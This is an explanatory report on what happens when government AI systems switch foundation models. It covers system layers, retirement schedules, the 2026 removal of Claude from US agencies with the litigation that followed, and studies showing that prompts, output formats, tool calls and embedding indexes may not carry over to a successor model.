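# The risks of replacing one foundation model with another in government systems

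## What replacing a model in a government system involves

In early March 2026, the US State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in StateChat, its internal chatbot. President Trump had directed all agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's tools. StateChat kept its name, but its information now ended in May 2024, according to an internal document obtained by Nextgov/FCW (*State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, 2026). An anonymous source told the outlet that the Claude version had data from as late as June 2025.

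Claude and GPT-4.1 are foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that developers use to build many different applications. Government agencies mostly buy access to these models from a few companies and use them in chatbots, analysis tools and military software. Replacing a model means putting a different one, called the successor model, behind an existing application. The successor can come from the same vendor or another. StateChat's successor model had a knowledge cut-off, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, about a year earlier than that of the model it replaced. Other changes are harder to spot and can affect many people. MeriTalk reported that StateChat had more than 62,000 users by June 2026.

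### The layers of a government AI application

The model is one of several layers in a government system. Britain has published an unusually full account of the other layers in GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance. The technology ministry's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, lists the components, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service team that built the system, explains how they fit together.

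Suppose someone asks how to apply for a taxpayer reference number. The question comes in through the user interface, a mobile app. Ordinary code rejects it if it contains a phone number, an email address or a card number. The model (Claude Sonnet 4, when DSIT published the record in October 2025) then sorts the question into a type, such as a greeting or a request for advice, and picks one of a fixed set of response strategies. The next step is document search. A second model, Amazon's Titan, turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the application looks for the closest matches among roughly 700,000 passages of official guidance. It sends those passages to Claude along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user writes to it. These instructions require Claude to answer only from GOV.UK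 guidance and in GOV.UK style. Claude returns its answer in JSON, a strict data format that other software can parse, and a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the app shows it.

All of this runs on a cloud, in this case Amazon's AWS, which hosts the model, the search index and the application's own code. Vendors and cloud hosts may add their own filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Some applications also give the model tools, such as a database it can query. A model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps is called an agent, and agencies can now build agents with ready-made services. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced one such service for its government cloud in September.

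Several companies may be responsible for these layers. *State's AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that StateChat used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Palantir was helping with the interface and with integrating language models, Deloitte was analysing prompts and responses, and another firm was auditing the result. The 2026 replacement therefore returned StateChat to OpenAI, its first model vendor, but with a different model.

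Engineers who replace only the language model can keep much of the rest of the system. In GOV.UK Chat, the app, stored records and search index do not depend on Claude. The search index does depend on Titan, the embedding model. Replacing an embedding model takes more work because embeddings made by one model cannot be used with another. Microsoft, for example, tells customers who move between two of OpenAI's embedding models to generate new embeddings.

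Replacing a model affects the parts of the system that send it text or handle its output. GOV.UK Chat uses language models to sort questions, write answers and check them, so one replacement can alter three stages at once. The system prompt may stay the same, but *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt as a behavioural specification, which a different model may interpret differently. A new model may also fail to produce the output format the system needs. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint ruled out two OpenAI models early on because neither could reliably produce the XML format that the product needs.

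Code can also come to depend on one vendor. GOV.UK Chat's engineers first used Claude through an Amazon interface that serves many vendors' models. In July 2025 they switched to Anthropic's own software development kit. Their decision record, *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), gives sensible reasons: the shared interface did not support some of Claude's features and handled others badly. But the switch presumably means more work if the service moves to another vendor's model.

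The amount of work depends on what developers have built on top of the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined thousands of code changes in public software projects whose developers were replacing retired models. The median change added 6 lines where the application only sent prompts, 63 where it used tools or agents, 155 where it searched documents, and 693 where developers had further trained the old model on their own data. These were open-source projects rather than government systems, and counting lines of code leaves out the work of testing and security review.

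### Five kinds of replacement

Replacements differ in who decides on them and who hears about them.

A change of vendor is the most visible kind of replacement. The agency may choose it. GOV.UK Chat's developers tested OpenAI's models before turning to Claude, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). A higher authority may order it, as with StateChat. Or a software supplier may make the change for its customers. In April 2026, UiPath, which sells office automation software, switched the default model in its US public-sector assistant from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4o, citing executive branch guidance (*Autopilot release notes*, 2026). State and local governments outside the federal guidance could turn Anthropic's models back on if they knew about the change.

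Upgrades between models from the same vendor attract less notice. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026 and to federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise a day later, according to a spokesperson cited in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The same models reached Microsoft's government cloud two months later. The vendor decides which models to offer and when. Azure customers can stay on one version or update automatically, and an agency that chooses automatic updates in effect approves future versions before seeing them.

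When a vendor retires a model, the agency using it has to move to another. In Azure Government, Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after its commercial launch. It emails the owners of the affected cloud subscriptions, but not the people who use the chatbot, at least 60 days before the retirement and again at least 30 days before. The replacement becomes available for testing in the government cloud only about 30 days before the retirement. Microsoft upgrades some deployments automatically. When one version of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, for example, deployments with a matching offering moved to GPT-4.1.

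Different hosts can retire the same model on different dates. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.1 from its own service on 14 January 2027. Its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months, though it may shorten this over safety or compliance concerns. Microsoft's schedule keeps GPT-4.1 running in Azure Government until October 2027.

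Developers may not prepare for a model's retirement even when they have notice. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the moves away from retired models after the shutdown date, but reviewers classed only 40% of those late moves as repairs to a live service. Still, several developers learned of a retirement from an error message.

A vendor may also change a model without changing its name. According to *AI Assurance*, providers do not always publish an explicit list of changes when they update a hosted model. Customers may then learn of a change only from the model's answers, if at all. Agencies using Azure Government have some protection, though it rests on Microsoft's assurance that the weights of generally available models (the numbers set during training) stay fixed and that its security patches do not affect outputs.

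With automatic routing, software called a router sends each request to one of several models, weighing quality against cost, so two employees with similar questions may get answers from different models. The set of models can also change. In August 2026 Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to its router and dropped four older models, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). Customers on the default settings received the new set automatically, while those who had picked their own subset did not. This example comes from Microsoft's commercial cloud rather than its government one.

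### Why two models with the same score can behave differently

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its average score shows how many a model answered correctly, but not which ones. Two models can each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, with one missing ten on scattered topics and the other missing all ten of the questions on visa rules, which would matter a great deal to a consulate.

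Such differences begin with training data. Each vendor assembles its own, with its own cut-off date and its own thinly covered subjects. Vendors then train their models on human feedback. People compare or rate answers, and the vendor adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Vendors give raters different instructions, so models differ in how long their answers are, how much they hedge and how readily they contradict the user. Each vendor also decides which requests its models should decline, and enforces that through training, filters or contract terms.

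On 200 questions from a public test set, Casey and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat their old model's rate of correct answers by 7.2 percentage points and Amazon's Nova Pro beat it by 6.8. But Claude answered "I don't know" to 15 questions (7.5%) and Nova Pro to 8 (4.0%). These counts are too small to conclude much about either model, but they show how models with nearly equal rates of correct answers can differ in how often they say they don't know.

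A behavioural regression is something that the old model did acceptably and the successor does worse, whatever the overall scores say. Imagine an assistant that answers from an agency's manuals. Someone asks for a fee that no manual lists. The old model replied that it could not find the figure; the successor supplies a plausible one. The successor may be better at everything else, and its average may have gone up, but an employee who relied on that reply is worse off. (Engineers call a single test item that goes from right to wrong a negative flip.)

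### Clouds, networks and the authority to operate

An agency can only choose a successor that runs on infrastructure it is allowed to use, which may rule out the model with the best behaviour. The big vendors have long-term ties to particular clouds and chips. Google runs Gemini on its own, OpenAI has worked mainly with Microsoft, and Anthropic is close to Amazon. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, a defence official gave these ties as a key reason for Claude's early lead on the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude was the easiest model to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud. A government cloud may offer only a few models. In June 2026, Microsoft's retirement schedule for Azure Government listed only five OpenAI models, not counting embedding models.

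The system also needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval that a US government system must have before use. NIST defines *authorization to operate* as a senior official's decision to authorise an information system and explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. According to the State Department's *Generative AI Playbook* (2026), StateChat's approval took about a year. It let the chatbot work with diplomatic cables and internal reports. Without it, StateChat could have handled only non-sensitive material.

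Such an approval covers a system or a cloud service, and a new model can be introduced under it. GPT-5.6 reached agencies in a day because ChatGPT Enterprise already held an authorization from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. A model from outside the approved service takes longer to reach agencies. In both cases, security and privacy controls do not test whether the new model answers as well as the old one. An agency has to check that separately, as the State Department did with performance tests and independent evaluators before it launched StateChat.

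This helps explain why estimates of the effort vary so widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes an unnamed source close to Palantir as saying, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Defense One's sources, also unnamed, thought that replacing Claude's capability on classified networks could take from three months to more than a year. The first source was talking about installation, while Defense One's sources were including the work of reconfiguring data feeds and re-validating that the new model functioned as the military expected.

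### The case for replacing models and the case for caution

The most obvious reason to replace a model is that newer ones are often better. In Verint's trial, seven of the ten configurations that Casey and colleagues compared gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets. The company's main choice was also cheaper and faster, and the old prompt worked "surprisingly well" across models. An agency that declines every upgrade denies its staff these gains and still has to switch when the vendor retires the model, possibly in a hurry. The Government Digital Service (2026) built GOV.UK Chat to accept new models as they appear.

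Dependence on one supplier is another reason. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters he could not accept the risk of a model that "stops working" in the middle of a mission. Anthropic's executives reply that they limit how AI is used because it is unpredictable. Either way, an agency that can change vendors is better able to negotiate price and terms, and has an alternative if a service fails.

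Those who urge caution mostly accept all this, but they worry about replacements that nobody tests on the agency's own work. A new model makes different mistakes, and staff who have learned to catch the old model's mistakes will check for the wrong ones. *AI Assurance* recommends treating a change of model as a full software release and re-validating every step that calls it. Kim found little sign of this in practice, where 4.5% of the code changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite and most only changed the model's name.

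Testing takes time, though less with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine in which the software company Tursio runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until everything passes. It then runs the wider regression tests on the current workload. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the routine cut that to a couple of weeks.

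## The removal of Claude from US agencies in 2026

In 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Claude. Civilian agencies had to stop at once and the Pentagon had six months, whereas Tursio could take as long as its tests required. Some agencies changed models within days, while others kept buying Claude. Two courts issued opposing rulings on the government's treatment of Anthropic.

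### The contract dispute

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each received a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons. According to Defense One, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that the technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the undersecretary Emil Michael worried that Claude might stop working during a mission. Parnell said that unless Anthropic agreed by 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February 2026, the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare the company a supply-chain risk. Officials also threatened to invoke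 the Defense Production Act, which they could use to obtain Claude without the company's permission. Amodei replied that the two threats were contradictory, because they treated Anthropic as a security risk and Claude as essential to national security.

### The order and the designation

Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately. The Pentagon, however, had six months to phase it out, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a post on X, according to Lyons-Burt's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth also barred the Pentagon's contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have required defence contractors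 to stop using Claude even in their civilian work.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Amodei said officials had previously reserved the label for US adversaries and had never applied it to an American company.

News reports give different dates for the designation because it took several steps. Hegseth declared it on X on 27 February. Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, dates the designation to 3 March, presumably the day of the formal decision. According to Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, Anthropic received a letter from the department on 4 March. Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had "officially informed" Anthropic's leadership of the designation,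 effective immediately. Six months would end on 27 August if counted from Hegseth's post, or on 3 September if counted from the date Reuters gives.

### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In the federal district court for Northern California, it accused dozens of agencies and officials of retaliation and challenged Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under a law that protects the defence industrial base. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers federal purchasing more broadly.

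In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures while the case went on. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, she ruled mostly for Anthropic. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that she found the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and denied it the notice that due process requires. She also found that Hegseth had not followed the established process for a designation. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because the government was still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. She sided with the government on the separation of powers and on claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary measures.

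Lin's ruling does not require anyone to use Claude. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". An agency can therefore still replace Claude because it prefers another model or another vendor's terms.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic after the company refused to lift its two limits, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

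On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Commentators on Lawfare mostly asked whether the panel had read the law correctly and whether its decision would last. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

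Unless the full court steps in, one designation is void and the other stands. It is not obvious how the Pentagon can apply the remaining designation without breaching Lin's order. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop in early September that the government would have to answer that question.

### StateChat's older information

Besides replacing the model behind StateChat, the State Department gave employees until 6 March, a week after the order, to move their custom GPTs off Claude. Custom GPTs are versions of a chatbot that users set up for particular tasks. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that Claude was no longer available on the department's generative AI platform.

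With the older cut-off, the chatbot's built-in information was about 22 months old in March 2026 instead of about nine. The missing period includes the November 2024 US presidential election and the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria a month later. A diplomat who asked GPT-4.1 about Syria without giving it any newer material might get an answer written as if Assad were still in power.

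The older training cut-off matters less when StateChat works from documents, such as a recent cable an employee uploads for a summary, because these can cover events after the model's training. The risk is greater when an employee asks a general question and the model answers from its training, particularly if the employee is used to more recent answers. The older cut-off is documented, but Nextgov/FCW did not report any mistakes resulting from the change, so the harm is only a reasonable worry.

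It is unclear whether the department has since upgraded the model. StateChat has continued to grow. In July the department published its *Generative AI Playbook* for other agencies (Smith 2026, *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*). By October it had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. Nextgov/FCW also reported that OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 models were available for government work by early August. If StateChat were still running on GPT-4.1 in December 2026, the model's training data would be more than two and a half years old.

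### Civilian agencies that kept buying Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced Claude only in part. It had rolled the model out to its whole workforce in December 2025, when Anthropic was offering it to agencies for $1. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, also used Claude in its chatbot, Elsa. After Trump's order, the FDA began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini.

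Yet HHS still had a Claude deployment in October. On 19 October it gave notice that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition, to keep the service running until it could hold a competition among several vendors. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department argued only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis.

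Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, doubted HHS's claim. She told FedScoop that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the department seemed to be admitting it depended on Claude. If switching had become too painful or expensive, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite plenty of warnings. The FDA's move to Gemini also makes the claim harder to accept, although a service for the entire workforce may need features that Elsa does not.

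Other agencies were more willing to buy from Anthropic. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through a reseller in May and July, according to contract records cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The top IT official at the Energy Department, which first bought Claude in 2024, said that "everybody wants" it. According to news reports, even the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos.

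Senior officials publicly disagreed about Anthropic's standing with the government. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the company and the government were "in tune together". Michael posted the next day that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide purchases, made the position clearer for civilian agencies on 27 October, eight months after the president told every agency to stop using Claude. It announced a new agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

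The new agreement also replaces the $1 promotional price with a charge for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI had moved to the same kind of pricing in September. The research firm Gartner warns that such bills are hard to predict. Replacing a model could make them even harder to predict, because two models may answer the same question at different lengths.

### Claude and the Maven system

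Replacing Claude was a bigger job at the Pentagon. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and before the order it was the only leading model available on them. The military used Claude tools in its operations against Iran and, according to Reuters' sources, kept using them after the designation. The department did not know the full extent of its own use, and in February it was reportedly still asking commands how much they relied on Anthropic. After the designation, it ordered contractors to report their reliance on the company's products and start phasing them out.

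Much of the difficulty concerned the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Two people familiar with the system told Reuters that developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build several of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). Claude also ran inside the system. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

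Removing Claude took most of the year. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

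New models also arrived slowly on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, which serves more than 3 million people. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, but the dispute ended the plan for Claude. In February a defence official expected more leading models to be widely available there before the summer, but ChatGPT and Grok did not join until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

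### The reported costs

Most of what the public knows about how the removal affected military users comes from the Reuters story, which quoted most of its sources anonymously. One official said that staff were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, including querying large datasets, in tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Many had also relied on Claude Code to write software, and a senior official said they were frustrated but should not depend on one tool.

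Some government staff delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another vendor or remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

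Some of these accounts are stronger evidence than others. The official who described the move to Excel reported a change in how people worked, which is useful evidence even though the official was unnamed and gave no count of hours lost. An IT contractor who thought the order was a mistake offered the opinion that Claude "is the best". The contractor also said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Anyone with access to the system could check this by repeating a query, but Reuters reported no such test.

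Estimates of how long the replacement would take ranged from three to eighteen months.

| Estimate | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Three months or longer | Unnamed sources, before the order (Defense One) | Getting an equally powerful model back onto classified networks |
| Six months | Hegseth, 27 February (Bloomberg Government) | The official deadline for handing over to another provider |
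| Twelve months or longer | Unnamed sources, before the order (Defense One) | Replacing Claude's capability |
| 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security (Air Force Times) | Certifying a new system in place of an existing one |

### Michael's account in September

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

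If Michael was right, the Pentagon missed its six-month deadline by only a few weeks and easily beat the longest estimates. But in the remarks Vincent quotes, Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, or when Maven had moved. The department was still testing replacements for classified systems in June, which suggests that Maven moved in early summer at the soonest, unless it went ahead of the other systems. Moving a workload means only that it now runs on another model, so Michael's figure does not show whether Palantir had rebuilt everything Claude used to do, or whether the results were as good.

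Michael said that users were happy. He said people on Maven who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He also said that each model had different strengths depending on the mission.

This is the main evidence that the replacement improved things, and it deserves about as much caution as the complaints. Michael gave his name and was well placed to hear from users. But he was also one of Anthropic's main opponents in the dispute, and he passed on other people's impressions without numbers. His comparison also involved newer versions of ChatGPT. If the users were comparing them with an older version of Claude, some of the improvement may have come from having a more recent model, and a newer Claude might have improved things too. His praise for Grok's speed is compatible with the contractor's complaint, because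 a model can be both fast and inconsistent.

Another official, speaking anonymously at the same conference, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform for the difference. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect other software to the models or use the models inside an email inbox. Adding Claude to the platform would not have removed these limits.

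### Depending on one vendor

Michael drew a broader lesson. He told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whether or not it had fallen out with Anthropic. The leading model changes every month, he said, perhaps every week, and a military tied to one vendor could find itself using a model that had fallen behind. An unnamed official made a similar case when ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, promising a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". (Vendor lock-in is the position of a customer for whom leaving a supplier has become too difficult or expensive.)

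The events of 2026 support the basic argument. If the Pentagon had already been running a second leading model on its classified networks, it could have started moving work in March instead of first having to install one. Civilian agencies can become dependent too, as HHS did within a year of giving Claude to all its staff.

Approving several vendors does not by itself make it easy to leave one of them. Maven's developers would have needed to rebuild workflows made for Claude even if ChatGPT had been available on the same network all along. To switch quickly, an agency has to test its important workflows on at least two models and repeat the tests whenever one of the vendors releases an update. This is expensive, and it makes most sense for systems where an interruption would do serious harm. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could reasonably accept the risk.

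Michael's argument also counts against excluding Anthropic. If the best model changes from month to month, Anthropic will sometimes have it, and the Pentagon will be unable to use it. The Pentagon answers that it cannot depend on a model whose maker restricts how the military uses it, however good the model is. Two of the three judges in Washington found this position reasonable.

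## Prompts, tools and users fitted to the old model

An agency that has bought access to a second vendor's model still has applications that developers built around the first. Maven's workflows are the largest known case, but the same thing happens on a small scale whenever an employee adjusts a chatbot's instructions until it gives the right answers. Some of those adjustments stop working when another model takes its place. If this causes an error message, an engineer looks for the cause. The failure is harder to catch when the application keeps producing answers, and it can then go unnoticed for months.

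### Prompts tuned by trial and error

Most developers write a system prompt by trying a draft on real questions and adding instructions to fix what goes wrong. For example, they might tell the model to be brief if it rambles, or add a rule against making up form numbers. After a year the prompt may contain dozens of these corrections, many of them aimed at the habits of one model. A successor that already writes short answers may follow the instruction to be brief by leaving out an exception or a deadline, and a user who sees only the short answer cannot tell what is missing.

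In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on five sets of programming problems. They ran GPT-4o's prompt unchanged on o3, a stronger OpenAI model, and then tested o3 with a prompt their own software had adapted for it. The table gives the percentage of problems each combination solved at the first attempt.

| Problem set | GPT-4o | o3, old prompt | o3, adapted prompt |
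|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| MBPP | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| APPS | 12.0 | 32.7 | 36.4 |
| xCodeEval | 37.0 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| CodeContests | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 |

The first two columns of figures show that o3 did better than GPT-4o on four of the five sets even with the old prompt. On MBPP it did about two points worse until it had its own prompt. The other losses are harder to notice because o3 still beat GPT-4o. On CodeContests, o3 scored nearly eight points lower with the old prompt than with its own, but an agency that compared it only with GPT-4o would have seen a huge improvement.

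Reusing prompts can reduce performance more when the new model is weaker than the old one. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7% of the HumanEval problems with GPT-5's best prompt, against 79.5% with its own. GPT-5 scored only 2.4 points lower with Llama's best prompt than with its own. Agencies sometimes have to accept a weaker model because it is the one approved for their network, and they would then have more reason to rewrite their prompts. Wang and colleagues were promoting a tool that rewrites prompts for a new model, so they had an interest in finding that reused prompts perform poorly.

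### How much of a tuned prompt carries over

Other studies also find that prompts tuned for one model keep some of their benefit on another. Many of them compare the reused prompt with an untuned one, which is easier to beat than the best prompt for the new model.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, took a one-sentence instruction to solve a chess puzzle and used software to tune it for each of several models. They then gave each model the prompts tuned for the others. In 31 of the 49 pairings, the model solved more of the 559 test puzzles, in 16 it solved fewer, and in two it solved the same number. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that had gained most from tuning, made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models in the study,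 improved the results of all seven of the others.

On programming tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that models gained an average of 3.5 points when given their own prompts and 1.3 points when given another model's. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 and moved to Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. Most still helped, though generally less, and a few did worse than the untuned originals. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), however, instructions tuned on a mid-tier model raised a more capable model's score from 72.5% to 80%, though on a single task.

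Using a prompt written for another model can change many answers even when average accuracy changes little. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped system prompts among 11 models and tested them on 400 questions from a logical inference benchmark. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, but the borrowed prompts changed about one answer in ten. In an office that sorts applications, that could change the results for a tenth of applicants.

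Developers often trim prompts to save money, and they may be removing words that the current model doesn't need but the next one does. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked example in a prompt down to the shortest version that still worked on one model, then tried it on five others. Most of these short prompts also worked on the other models, but one made for a Qwen model failed on all five. When the same Qwen model ran at a different randomness setting, the procedure produced a longer example of about 97 tokens, which worked on the others with 93.4% accuracy.

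The most useful evidence for an agency comes from *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos et al., 2026), an Amazon study that used about 128,000 labelled examples from a product catalogue. The researchers divided each prompt into the task description, the rules for the output's structure, and the conventions of a particular vendor's interface. The task description carried over reliably to a new model, but the other two parts often broke, so the researchers' software rewrote only those.

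With the old prompt, Amazon's Nova Lite model found 67.8% of the product details it should have found. A prompt rewritten by software raised this to 71.6%, about the same as one written by human experts. The experts needed around 60 working days for each model, while the software needed two days of human oversight. The improvement was not always worth the extra cost. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rewritten prompt raised the overall accuracy score by about half a point and the cost of each request from 5 cents to 16.

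### Output formats and tool calls

When software reads a model's output, a small change in format can break the software. GOV.UK Chat expects JSON, and its parser may reject an answer if the new model adds a friendly sentence before the opening bracket. The failure is visible unless the application retries, without reporting the error, until it gets an answer it can read. The agency then sees only slower answers and a larger bill.

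Models differ a lot in how well they keep to a format. Lesort and colleagues gave every model a list of the legal chess moves and asked for one of them in JSON. With the same basic prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned an illegal move 0.2% of the time and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor 9% of the time. The researchers attribute part of this to bad formatting.

Output can also be correctly formatted but wrong. Amazon prompted the model to write "[NO]" if a product record lacked a detail and "[NA]" if the detail did not apply to the product. A successor that confused the two codes would still produce valid JSON. In a benefits system, the same confusion could turn "the applicant did not state an income" into "income is not relevant to this applicant", and a parser would not detect the error.

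Tool calls also depend on a format shared by the model and the application. To search a database, the model writes a request that names the tool and the search terms, and the application runs the search and returns the result. Vendors format these messages differently. Llama 3, for instance, labels tool calls with a special role called "ipython", which Wang and colleagues note is absent from GPT models. If the successor writes its request in the wrong form, the application usually reports an error. No error appears if the successor does not call the tool at all. Suppose an employee asks how many days an applicant has left to appeal. The old model looked up the case, while the successor gives the usual 30 days from its training data. That answer looks the same on the screen and may be right most of the time.

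### Search indexes and context length

A search index works only with the model that made its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. Another model may represent the same sentence with quite different numbers.

If the new embedding model produces longer or shorter lists of numbers than the old one, the database normally rejects them, and the engineers learn of the mismatch at once. But two of OpenAI's embedding models, text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small, both produce 1,536 numbers by default. An engineer who switched from one to the other without rebuilding the index would see no error. The search would still return its closest matches, but they would have little to do with the question, and the language model would try to answer from them.

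Replacing an embedding model can cause errors even when the index is properly rebuilt. Many applications ignore passages that score below a minimum similarity, which developers set by looking at one model's scores. If the new model generally gives lower scores, a chatbot may start telling people it has no guidance on subjects its index covers well.

The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, ranged from 128,000 tokens to a million among the models that Venkataraman and colleagues compared. Vendors also divide text into tokens differently. In the chess study, the same basic prompt averaged 427 tokens on GPT-4o Mini and 646 on Claude Haiku 4.5. A long case file that fitted into the old model's window may therefore not fit into its successor's, even if both windows are officially the same size.

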